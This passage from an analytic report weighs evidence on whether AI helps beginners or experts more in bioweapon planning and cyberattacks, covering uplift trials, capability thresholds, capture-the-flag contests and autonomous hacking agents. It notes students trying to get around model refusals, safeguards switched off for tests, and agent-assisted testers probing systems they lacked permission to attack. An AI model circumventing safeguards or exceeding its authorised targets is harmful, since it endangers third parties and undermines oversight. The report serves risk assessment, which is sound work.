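Participants in that study who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense when a model is usually right, but it would have been a bad strategy for Active Site's DNA assembly task, where the models were often wrong. Beginners can't easily tell how reliable a model is on a given task, which is one reason to test trained biologists as well.

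Participants in the Active Site trial varied widely in how much they used AI. Some hardly used it, and 40% never uploaded a photograph to a model, though photographs might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. Righetti thinks many participants were slow to learn how to use the models. If so, the trial would underestimate what an experienced user could achieve.

The trial's data give this explanation only limited support. Neither people who used AI more nor those who uploaded more photographs were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. If so, heavy use could have helped them without showing up in the comparison. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some beginners to much longer training in using AI.

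Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably not just tired of the work. Some may have learned from experience that a confident answer could be wrong.

### What people learned without AI

Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how a healthy dish of cells looks or how quickly someone moves, which are hard to describe in text. Videos can't give learners feedback, but the preference suggests that beginners needed demonstrations that the chatbots of 2025 did not provide.

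The trial also suggests that basic hands-on skill is easier to acquire than the strongest version of the barrier view implies. Without a teacher, about four-fifths of participants eventually met a strict standard for handling small volumes of liquid, with little difference between the groups. Early results were so poor that Active Site relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks, which fits Jia and colleagues' estimate that manual techniques take weeks to learn without supervision. Keeping human cells alive is a common example of work that depends on tacit knowledge, and 55% of the internet group succeeded at it.

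These findings count against the simple view that a lack of hands-on skill stops beginners, but they don't support the view that AI removes that barrier, since many people learned the skills without AI. The harder tasks are better evidence that hands-on skill still matters. Of the 29 AI users who had a workable plan for assembling DNA, 17 still failed. Better advice about the plan would not have been enough for them, though some may have made mistakes in the laboratory and others may have run out of time.

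*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found encouraging but very uncertain results. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a three-day task that involved making bacteria produce a protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
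|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If AI had no effect, the AI group would still lead by at least this much on the first attempt about one time in four by chance. The lead shrank to one person once everyone who had failed could try again. Laboratory staff briefly helped participants who got stuck, so the second attempts partly measure what beginners can do with an expert nearby. A recruit in an organized group is more likely to have that help than someone working alone.

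The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which the team had expected to suit untrained people. Many found it distracting and went back to written instructions. Its instructions also included pressing red buttons on equipment that had none. A beginner might spend time looking for the button, while an experienced scientist would ignore the instruction. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were often so long that they slowed people down.

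Researchers could separate the three explanations with a different kind of trial that divides beginners into three groups. The first would receive a correct plan from an expert and no further help, the second would use AI in the normal way, and the third would have an experienced AI user ask the questions for them. If the first group still failed, the likely obstacle would be hands-on skill. If the first group succeeded and the second failed, the cause would be bad advice or poor questions, and the third group's results would help show which.

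The evidence supports all three explanations to different degrees. Bad advice clearly hindered many people in the DNA assembly task, and it is the problem that newer models are most likely to have reduced. Poor questions probably hindered beginners too, but nobody has shown how much. A lack of hands-on skill could plausibly explain many of the other failures, particularly among people who already had a workable plan.

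### Know-how that AI can put into words

An AI model may be able to describe some tacit knowledge more easily than the person who has it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring for young children. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model 320 short conversations in which a child had made a mistake, along with replies from novice and expert tutors. The model had to infer how the experts decided what to say and write this out as a series of steps.

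The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and asked them to reply to other children's mistakes. One group received guidance from the model, another received guidance that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors, and a third received none. Each group had roughly 90 people. An AI model scored the replies from 0 to 10, and human tutors rated a sample as a check.

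Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. Guidance from the interviews reduced this gap to 0.43 points, and the model's guidance eliminated it, although the uncertainty was too large to show that novices and experts were equally good. The difference between the two kinds of guidance was statistically significant, so the model's guidance included something from the experts' behavior that they had not described in the interviews.

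Novices who used the model's guidance wrote replies that scored higher for caring, but their replies were not significantly more useful than those of novices who used the experts' guidance. The model had made encouragement a separate step, whereas the experts' guidance listed it among many options. Collins would call knowing to do this relational tacit knowledge, since somebody could have written it down. A language model can also learn from tutors' skill because it appears in what they write. Much of a biologist's skill is in movements and in judgments about what a sample looks like, and a model would need recordings of these to learn from them in the same way.

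The model also needed examples. When Cho and colleagues asked it to describe expert tutoring without showing it any conversations, its guidance did no better than the experts' own. This may favor organized groups with skilled members, who could record their work and use AI to turn the records into training for recruits. Such training might have helped a program like the Soviet one, where know-how was hard to move between sites. A person working alone would have to rely on what the model had learned from public sources.

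### What automated laboratories replace

People who lack hands-on skill can also have machines do the work. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment, plan the steps and operate the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes demonstrations in which the system improved a method for making DNA and also stored a digital message in DNA, then recovered it. Requesting an experiment takes much less practical skill than doing it by hand.

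People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with several equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, so they left out the kind of work that many of Active Site's beginners learned through practice. The scientists did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work or measure how much it would help them.

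Turner points out that AutoDNA still depends on human expertise even when the user supplies none. Automation therefore shifts much of the need for skill from the user to the people who build and maintain the laboratory. It could help an untrained person who has access to somebody else's facility, but the operator could screen requests and refuse some. AutoDNA simulates its instructions before running them, which can catch steps in the wrong order but doesn't assess whether the experiment is dangerous. To avoid outside screening, attackers would need their own laboratory, which would take money and technical staff. A well-funded group is much more likely to have these than a person working alone.

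## Whether skilled people gain more than beginners

Experts have less to learn from a chatbot than beginners do, but they can make better use of its answers. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give people at different skill levels the same task and the same AI, with an internet-only control group at each level. A 2024 OpenAI study came close to this design, but the experts and students in it used different versions of the model.

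### Two planning studies from 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience with 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each participant did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used AI scored the answers out of 10.

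GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points and of students' answers by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, since making many comparisons makes it more likely that one will show a large difference by luck.

The experts gained three and a half times as much accuracy as the students, but the gap could be due to the model they used instead of their skill. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent some time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also better educated than OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI declined to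 draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it, which gives some support to the leveling view.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise, in which researchers played attackers and had a much longer task. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Specialists in biology and security then rated how workable each plan was, from 1 to 9.

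The cells with AI averaged 3.30 and those without it 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). RAND tested so few cells that it could have missed a fairly large effect. Its published figures imply a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. One of the models also refused so many questions that its users went back to search engines.

Three extra cells, all with AI, are more informative about skill. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. The third knew a lot about AI but had no background in biology or operations, and it got the highest score. Mouton and colleagues attribute this mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers, not to the AI. The score is probably a little high, because the plan did not go through a review that lowered the others by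 more than half a point on average. Even so, people without biological training did well because they could find and interpret research in an unfamiliar field, which is a skill that a study will not measure if it sorts people by their degrees.

RAND concluded that a team's makeup seemed to matter more than its access to AI. It did not test an inexperienced cell without AI, so it could not measure how much AI helped inexperienced people. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so their results are poor evidence about current risk.

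### Trials with trained scientists

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies and lists only Anthropic as having run such a trial for biological weapons. It does not count OpenAI's older study. Most of the newer evidence on experts therefore comes from Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of each new model.

In a 2025 Anthropic trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists with the model reportedly scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology plan as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with the model reportedly scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for the control group. That gain was statistically significant, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

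The Mythos Preview result is a gain of 27 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.7. The novices in the computer-based study gained fewer points (12), but their ratio was higher (3.4). The two studies used different tasks, scoring and models, so the comparison is rough at best.

By June 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 with chemists as well. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet, all working independently. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but one unusually weak chemist in the three-person control group could have made a large difference. It also observed that people with more scientific expertise got more out of the model. In biology, it expected the model to speed up work "even (or perhaps especially)" for experts. This supports the amplifying view, but the evidence is mostly expert testers' impressions rather than a controlled comparison between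 skill levels.

All these trials measure written work. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. A plan can earn a higher score because it is more complete or better presented, and still fail in practice. As of mid-2026, there seems to be no published trial of how much AI helps experts in a wet lab.

That is a serious gap, because the same improvement in a written plan may help an expert more than a beginner. In Active Site's trial, many beginners who had a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed to carry it out. A trained biologist would presumably fail less often at that stage, so a better plan would more often lead to a better result. Planning trials could therefore understate how much more experts gain. But experts might also correct a bad plan in the laboratory without AI, which would make AI's contribution smaller.

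### Who catches the errors

AI may also narrow the gap between specialists and generalists. In a test of Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using AI and gave the pairs 16 hours to solve a defensive problem in plant biology. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility.

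If AI had made the two kinds of pair equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is weak evidence that the generalists were better, but it fits the idea that AI had removed the specialists' advantage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan. All the teams in both exercises had AI, so it is unclear how large the gap would have been without it.

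This narrows the skill gap among people who already have doctorates. It could matter for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose lead biologist was a virologist although its program depended on bacteria. Such a group may be able to recruit a competent scientist but not one with the right specialty.

The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had not mentioned. Anthropic found a similar pattern across its tests of Mythos 5.1. The model's plans tended to be optimistic and to understate practical obstacles until someone challenged them. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while other users carried them into their plans.

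Suppose, as an invented example, that a plan has ten steps, the AI gets each step wrong 10% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the plan. A beginner who catches no errors ends up with a sound plan 35% of the time, while an expert who catches 80% of the errors does so 82% of the time. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the figures become 90% and 98%. The expert's lead shrinks from 47 percentage points to 8, so the ability to spot mistakes helps most while AI is useful but unreliable.

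General training does not always provide that ability. In a small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, graduate-trained biologists worked on a question outside their field, and those with AI did slightly worse than those without. The difference was not statistically significant, but facts the model invented had misled some of the biologists who used it. Experts also disagree about how useful a model is. Two of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero.

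*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes recent tests in which OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to imitate attackers without specialized knowledge. The experts put simple, open-ended questions to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and judged it weak at coming up with new biological threats. That is mildly reassuring about new threats, but the tests didn't measure how much the model helps beginners, because they had no control group and experts who pretend to be ignorant can still recognize a promising answer.

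### How a company separates the two kinds of help

Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help to people with basic training and another, CB-2, for help that replaces rare experts. CB stands for chemical and biological.

| | CB-1 (lower) | CB-2 (higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
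| What the model does | Helps them significantly to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Kind of weapon | Known | New |
| Recent finding | Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching it (September 2026) | Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below it (November 2026) |

Both thresholds concern weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. The finding for Opus 5.5 is precautionary and does not show that someone with a science degree could succeed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

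These findings don't show that beginners gain more than experts, because the thresholds differ in the kind of weapon and the amount of help as well as in the user's skill. CB-2 requires the model to replace a leading specialist, so a model that makes a team of specialists much faster can still fall short of it. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but thought it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

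Anthropic called that judgment much less clear than its earlier ones but still restricted the model's help with advanced biology. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model eases particular bottlenecks. Such levels might also cover a trained team using AI to make a known weapon, a case that neither definition directly addresses. The safeguards meant for beginners would hinder that team too, but a finding about beginners doesn't indicate how much the team would gain.

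GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents both make specialized biological AI tools easier for novices to use and let experts generate and test many more designs. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying uses of Claude, all involving scientists, so trained people are already a practical concern.

Safeguards can change who gains more. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This keeps the strongest help away from most amateurs, but it could give that help to a malicious insider at a legitimate institution. The US Justice Department believed Bruce Ivins was such an insider.

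### Evidence from ordinary work

Studies of AI in ordinary jobs are much larger than weapons trials, and they can measure real results instead of grading plans. Some find that beginners gain the most from AI, while others find that strong performers do.

Customer support is the best-known case of beginners gaining most from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. The less experienced and skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so its suggestions could pass on the habits of good agents to new ones. Agents could also find out quickly whether a suggestion had worked, because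 they were still talking to the customer.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) found the opposite among small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave some owners a GPT-4-based mentor that offered business advice over WhatsApp. It had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15%, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Business advice is hard to judge because the results take time and depend on local conditions.

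The difference probably depends on whether users can judge the AI's answers. A beginner can catch up by following the AI if it is usually right or its mistakes show up at once. When its advice is uneven and feedback is slow, people with good judgment have an advantage because they can pick out what is useful. This explanation is unproven, and Otis and colleagues suggest that the weaker owners may have done worse partly because they asked for help with harder problems.

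*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 had mixed effects on the work of 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who started below average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. On a task chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Trained professionals can evidently miss a convincing mistake, which fits the experience of Esvelt's biologists.

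A biological weapons project is more like running a business in Kenya than answering a support call, because mistakes may not show up for weeks and someone working in secret can't easily ask a colleague whether the advice is sensible. So for now, people with relevant training probably gain more from AI on this kind of project than complete beginners, at least in percentage points. That advantage should shrink as models make fewer mistakes, and it may be much smaller on tasks where a computer immediately shows whether something has worked.

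### The missing test of organized groups

Nearly all the evidence on skill comes from people working alone or in pairs. In one exception, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams of three, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams thought the model helped them moderately or a lot at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic does not describe any teams that worked without the model, so these opinions are the test's main evidence of uplift.

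RAND compared teams with and without AI, but it assembled them for the exercise. The teams had no recruits to train, no earlier failures to learn from, and no need to hide from the police or satisfy a leader like Asahara. Nobody attempted the same task alone, so the results can't show whether AI helps a team more than an individual.

Researchers could test whether AI helps individuals or established teams more by giving both a harmless task. The teams could be existing laboratory groups, and everyone would have the same level of training. Half of the individuals and half of the teams would have AI. Individuals should gain more if AI mainly replaces colleagues, while teams should gain more if it is most useful to people who can divide up the work and check one another's answers. No published trial in biology appears to have made this comparison or measured how much AI helps an organized group.

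## Hacking by beginners, tested with chatbots and with agents

Hacking needs no laboratory, and a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. Instructions and ready-made tools have been public for decades, yet skilled hackers are still scarce. Hacking is therefore a good test of whether AI can supply skill to people who already have information.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated skill from the ability to do damage, which used to go together. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told US senators that they could shut down the internet in half an hour. They were partly boasting, but at the time a serious attack did require skill. "Script kiddies", an insulting name for people who run attack tools that others wrote, can do some damage with little skill. As the tools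 improved and spread, the number of possible attackers grew, and Schneier expects AI to increase it much faster.

Schneier worries about this partly because people who train for years in a field such as medicine also learn its ethics, and those who skip the training may never learn them. The argument is weaker for hacking, since many hackers learned their skills outside any profession.

### An organized group with few skilled hackers

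In 2015 the Islamic State had territory, money and an effective online propaganda operation, but its hackers were weak. That January, hackers who claimed links to the group took over the Twitter and YouTube accounts of US Central Command. Nearly all the documents they posted were already public. In March, the self-described Islamic State Hacking Division published the names and addresses of about 100 members of the US military. An FBI agent later said the bureau did not think the list came from hacking. Junaid Hussain, the British militant behind the list, was good at searching public sources and had paid for a commercial database. In 2017 a senior official at the US National Counterterrorism Center said the Islamic State had "minimal hacking skills".

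An outsider carried out one of the more sophisticated break-ins on the group's behalf. Ardit Ferizi, a computer science student from Kosovo living in Malaysia, already led a hacking group that had compromised more than 20,000 websites. In June 2015 he broke into an American company's server and copied the details of about 100,000 customers. He picked out 1,351 government and military personnel and sent the list to Hussain, who published it in August. Malaysian police arrested Ferizi the next month.

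The Islamic State was therefore well organized but had little skill at hacking. It gave hackers a cause and an audience but didn't make them much better at hacking. AI that supplied the skill would have helped the group do without Ferizi.

Analysts disagree about whether the Hacking Division was an official part of the Islamic State, which weakens the case. The Islamic State's leaders may never have seriously tried to build a hacking force. Much of the evidence also comes from American prosecutions, which leave out anyone skilled enough to avoid being caught.

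### Small gains with chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Both groups attempted three simulated attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete break-in.

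AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants finished a whole chain. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains are little help in judging who gains more from AI. The table shows the results that suggest a larger benefit for novices.

| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 points higher | 5 points higher |
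| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that AI narrows the skill gap. The novices' extra gain of 13 points could easily be due to chance. If half the participants were novices and about half of each group finished, the margin of error would be roughly 30 points either way. The differences in speed were not significant either, and they cover only people who finished. If some weaker novices finished only because they had AI, and finished slowly, the comparison would understate how much time AI saved the others.

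AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skill or enough motivation to continue. It differs from "execution" uplift, which would have improved their performance throughout the chain.

To see why this distinction matters, suppose an attack has five steps, and a beginner has a 40% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing each later one.

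| | First step | Each later step | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 50% | 2.5% |
| AI helps only at the start | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| AI helps only after the start | 40% | 80% | 16% |

In this example, help at the start doubles the success rate from 2.5% to 5%, but a trial of 157 people would probably be too small to detect the increase. Such help could still matter outside a trial. RAND's participants had eight hours for the harder challenges, while a real attacker who gets past the first step may keep going for weeks. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to keep fixing known weaknesses.

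*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, also found modest gains. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple tasks. Those with code written by AI models from mid-2025 got about 0.88 of a step further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). When the researchers instead calculated an effect for each task and combined the eight, they still found a gain, but it was not statistically significant.

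Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. This supports the leveling view, but some of the improvement may be luck, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next even without help.

### When the user holds the model back

AI may have added so little in these trials because the models were too weak, or because beginners could not use them well. A hacking competition at an American university can help separate these explanations, because people and agents attempted the same challenges with the same models.

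*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest, in which players prove they have solved a challenge by finding a hidden piece of text. Participants could use an AI assistant that ran on any of three Claude models. The 17 challenges were new, so neither the players nor the models could have seen published solutions.

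Of the participants with little expertise in either hacking or AI, 85% solved one challenge or none. Of those who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI, 91% solved more than one. The researchers measured AI expertise by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had some practice at this kind of problem, even if they rated their knowledge of hacking as low. The result is therefore weak evidence that skill with AI can replace skill at hacking.

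The chat records show that many beginners wasted the help by pasting in a whole challenge and asking for the answer. Some of the weakest teams did this repeatedly. Players of all levels usually just passed messages between the assistant and the computer, running whatever it suggested and reporting the result, typically within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggested commands. One participant did better by asking the assistant to explain things, and finished with the second-highest score among people with no experience. Even this participant said the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

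During the contest, Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to four agents, each running on the same three models. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, would have come third.

This suggests that the models could solve many of the challenges but people often hindered them. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because each had up to three attempts at a challenge and the second-place score was the best of 12 combinations of agent and model. Scores also depended heavily on the model. The agent that scored 4,900 with its best model scored only 1,100 with the weakest.

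### When the agent does the work

In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's own challenges to an agent, Claude Code, using two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Months earlier, almost nobody had finished the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours.

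The retest had no control group. RAND's researchers operated the agent, and a novice might not have known what to do when a process got stuck. One model also had an easier task because it used progress that another had already made on a target. The retest changed two things at once, since the models were newer and they worked as agents. The competition suggests that using agents mattered by itself, because agents there beat most human teams without newer models. Even so, RAND's result is strong evidence about these particular challenges, because the agent solved all of them so quickly and cheaply.

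AI could add so little in one study and so much in the next because a chatbot has to teach the user a skill, while an agent can do the work itself. A chatbot's user has to understand the advice, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. An agent can take a goal from the user, run a command, read the error message and try something else, so it supplies much of the know-how that a beginner lacks.

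A beginner who succeeds with an agent may be no more skilled afterward. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one student who used a hacking agent for almost a year. They concluded that the agent made it easier to start by giving the student structure and an overview, but warned of dependence. This is weak evidence, because the student co-wrote the paper and had about six years of experience in other computer work. Some people may learn from agents, but an attacker can find them useful without learning anything.

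When an agent replaces the user's skill, the question of who gains more also becomes simpler. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time whoever uses it, while a novice working alone succeeds 5% of the time and an expert 60%. The agent then raises the novice's success rate by 85 percentage points and the expert's by 30.

| | Without AI | With the agent | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
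| Novice | 5% | 90% | 85 points | 18 | 171 |
| Expert | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 1.5 | 6 |

The leveling view is correct for any task on which the agent's success doesn't depend on its user. On such a task, the novice gains more than the trained team on every measure, not just on some as in the earlier example, and the gap between them disappears. Agents come closest to this on tasks like RAND's, where the goal is clear and the agent can check whether it has succeeded.

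### What a skilled user still adds

In a real break-in, an attacker has to choose among many possible routes and decide when to give up on one. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 people experienced in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired people of similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an agent, Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

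| | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 15% | 65% | No |

The agent alone found many weaknesses but never got past the outer part of the network. People with the agent got further, partly because they questioned its judgment. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one user told it to keep looking, and it eventually got in. Another user accepted a similar report and stopped. A beginner would probably find it harder to know which reports to believe.

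This seems to be only weak support for the amplifying view, because Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone just once. If the agent had the same 65% chance of success as the people who used it, a single run would fail about one time in three. A stronger model might also need less direction. The study included no true beginners, so it shows that AI can greatly help trained people, but not whether it helps them more than it helps novices.

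Someone without AI got the highest score. Of the 13 people who reached the internal network with the agent, 12 first got in through the same weak point. Two people without AI took a different route, where nobody with the agent succeeded. Many beginners with the same agent might therefore attack in similar ways, and fixing one weakness could stop most of them. Skilled people may be more dangerous than these beginners against a network whose owner has already fixed the weaknesses that agents find easily.

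The agent also led more people to test systems they didn't have permission to attack. Three-quarters of those who used it did so, compared with 10% of those without it. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but an agent that tests systems other than the intended target could attract attention that a careful attacker would avoid.

### Networks with defenders

In RAND's challenges, nobody tried to detect or stop the agent, so its mistakes had almost no consequences. On a network with a security team, each mistake could reveal the attack. If defenders had a 10% chance of noticing each mistake, an attacker who made 20 mistakes would escape notice 12% of the time, while one who made five would escape notice 59% of the time. If skilled users help an agent make fewer mistakes, they could regain an advantage that doesn't appear in tests without defenders. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests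 with active defenders for this reason.

Agents can now complete harder tests. AISI tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In AISI's tests the next month, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that no model had solved before.

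These networks were weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. Both models solved it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

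Zero Energy weakens the objection that agents can only follow a path someone has set up for them. No security team was watching, so it doesn't show what would happen against active defenders. A setup error also gave the model a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

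The consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, tested 18 models, and only one could carry out a complete attack. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, part of the test used a defended network, and the firm scored models by what the security logs and sensors recorded. But the models lacked the software that normally connects them to tools and memory, which Booz Allen says can greatly increase their capabilities. The test therefore probably understates what a complete agent could do.

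Defenders can use AI too. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search their own research platform for security problems, and they found and fixed several real ones. Tests that measure only attackers don't account for this. An agent might raise a beginner's chance of breaking into an old, neglected system but barely change their chance against an organization that has already used AI to find and fix its own weaknesses.

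Safeguards may also keep beginners from using the strongest agents for attacks. Half of the AI users in RAND's trial met refusals, which slowed them down, and AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, offer much less protection because users can remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that in mid-2026 the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. One of them, GLM-5.2, roughly matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but did worse on long attacks. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models RAND used to solve its challenges, so by June 2026 a beginner could probably have solved at least some of those challenges with an open-weight model.

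## What real attackers have done with AI

RAND's agent retest suggests that beginners could now carry out attacks that almost nobody had completed with a chatbot a few months earlier. If so, there should be signs of it outside tests. Researchers have looked for these signs in criminals' forum discussions and in the files and chat records attackers leave behind. The forum discussions suggest that AI mostly helps people who already have skills, but several attacks in 2026 suggest that people with little skill can now break into many poorly defended systems.

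### What criminals say to one another

The largest study of the forums is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They took about 98,000 discussions from a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. The discussions all mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They analyzed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of the three researchers read more than 20,000 others.

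Forum members often talked about AI, but few had found a criminal use for it that required technical skill. Those who could already program said it saved them time on ordinary software, often for a legitimate job or a hobby. Beginners who tried to build attack tools with it tended to get code they couldn't repair, and more experienced members sometimes mocked them. One member warned that people who don't understand code won't know which part has broken and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. Many beginners in the university hacking competition had the same difficulty.

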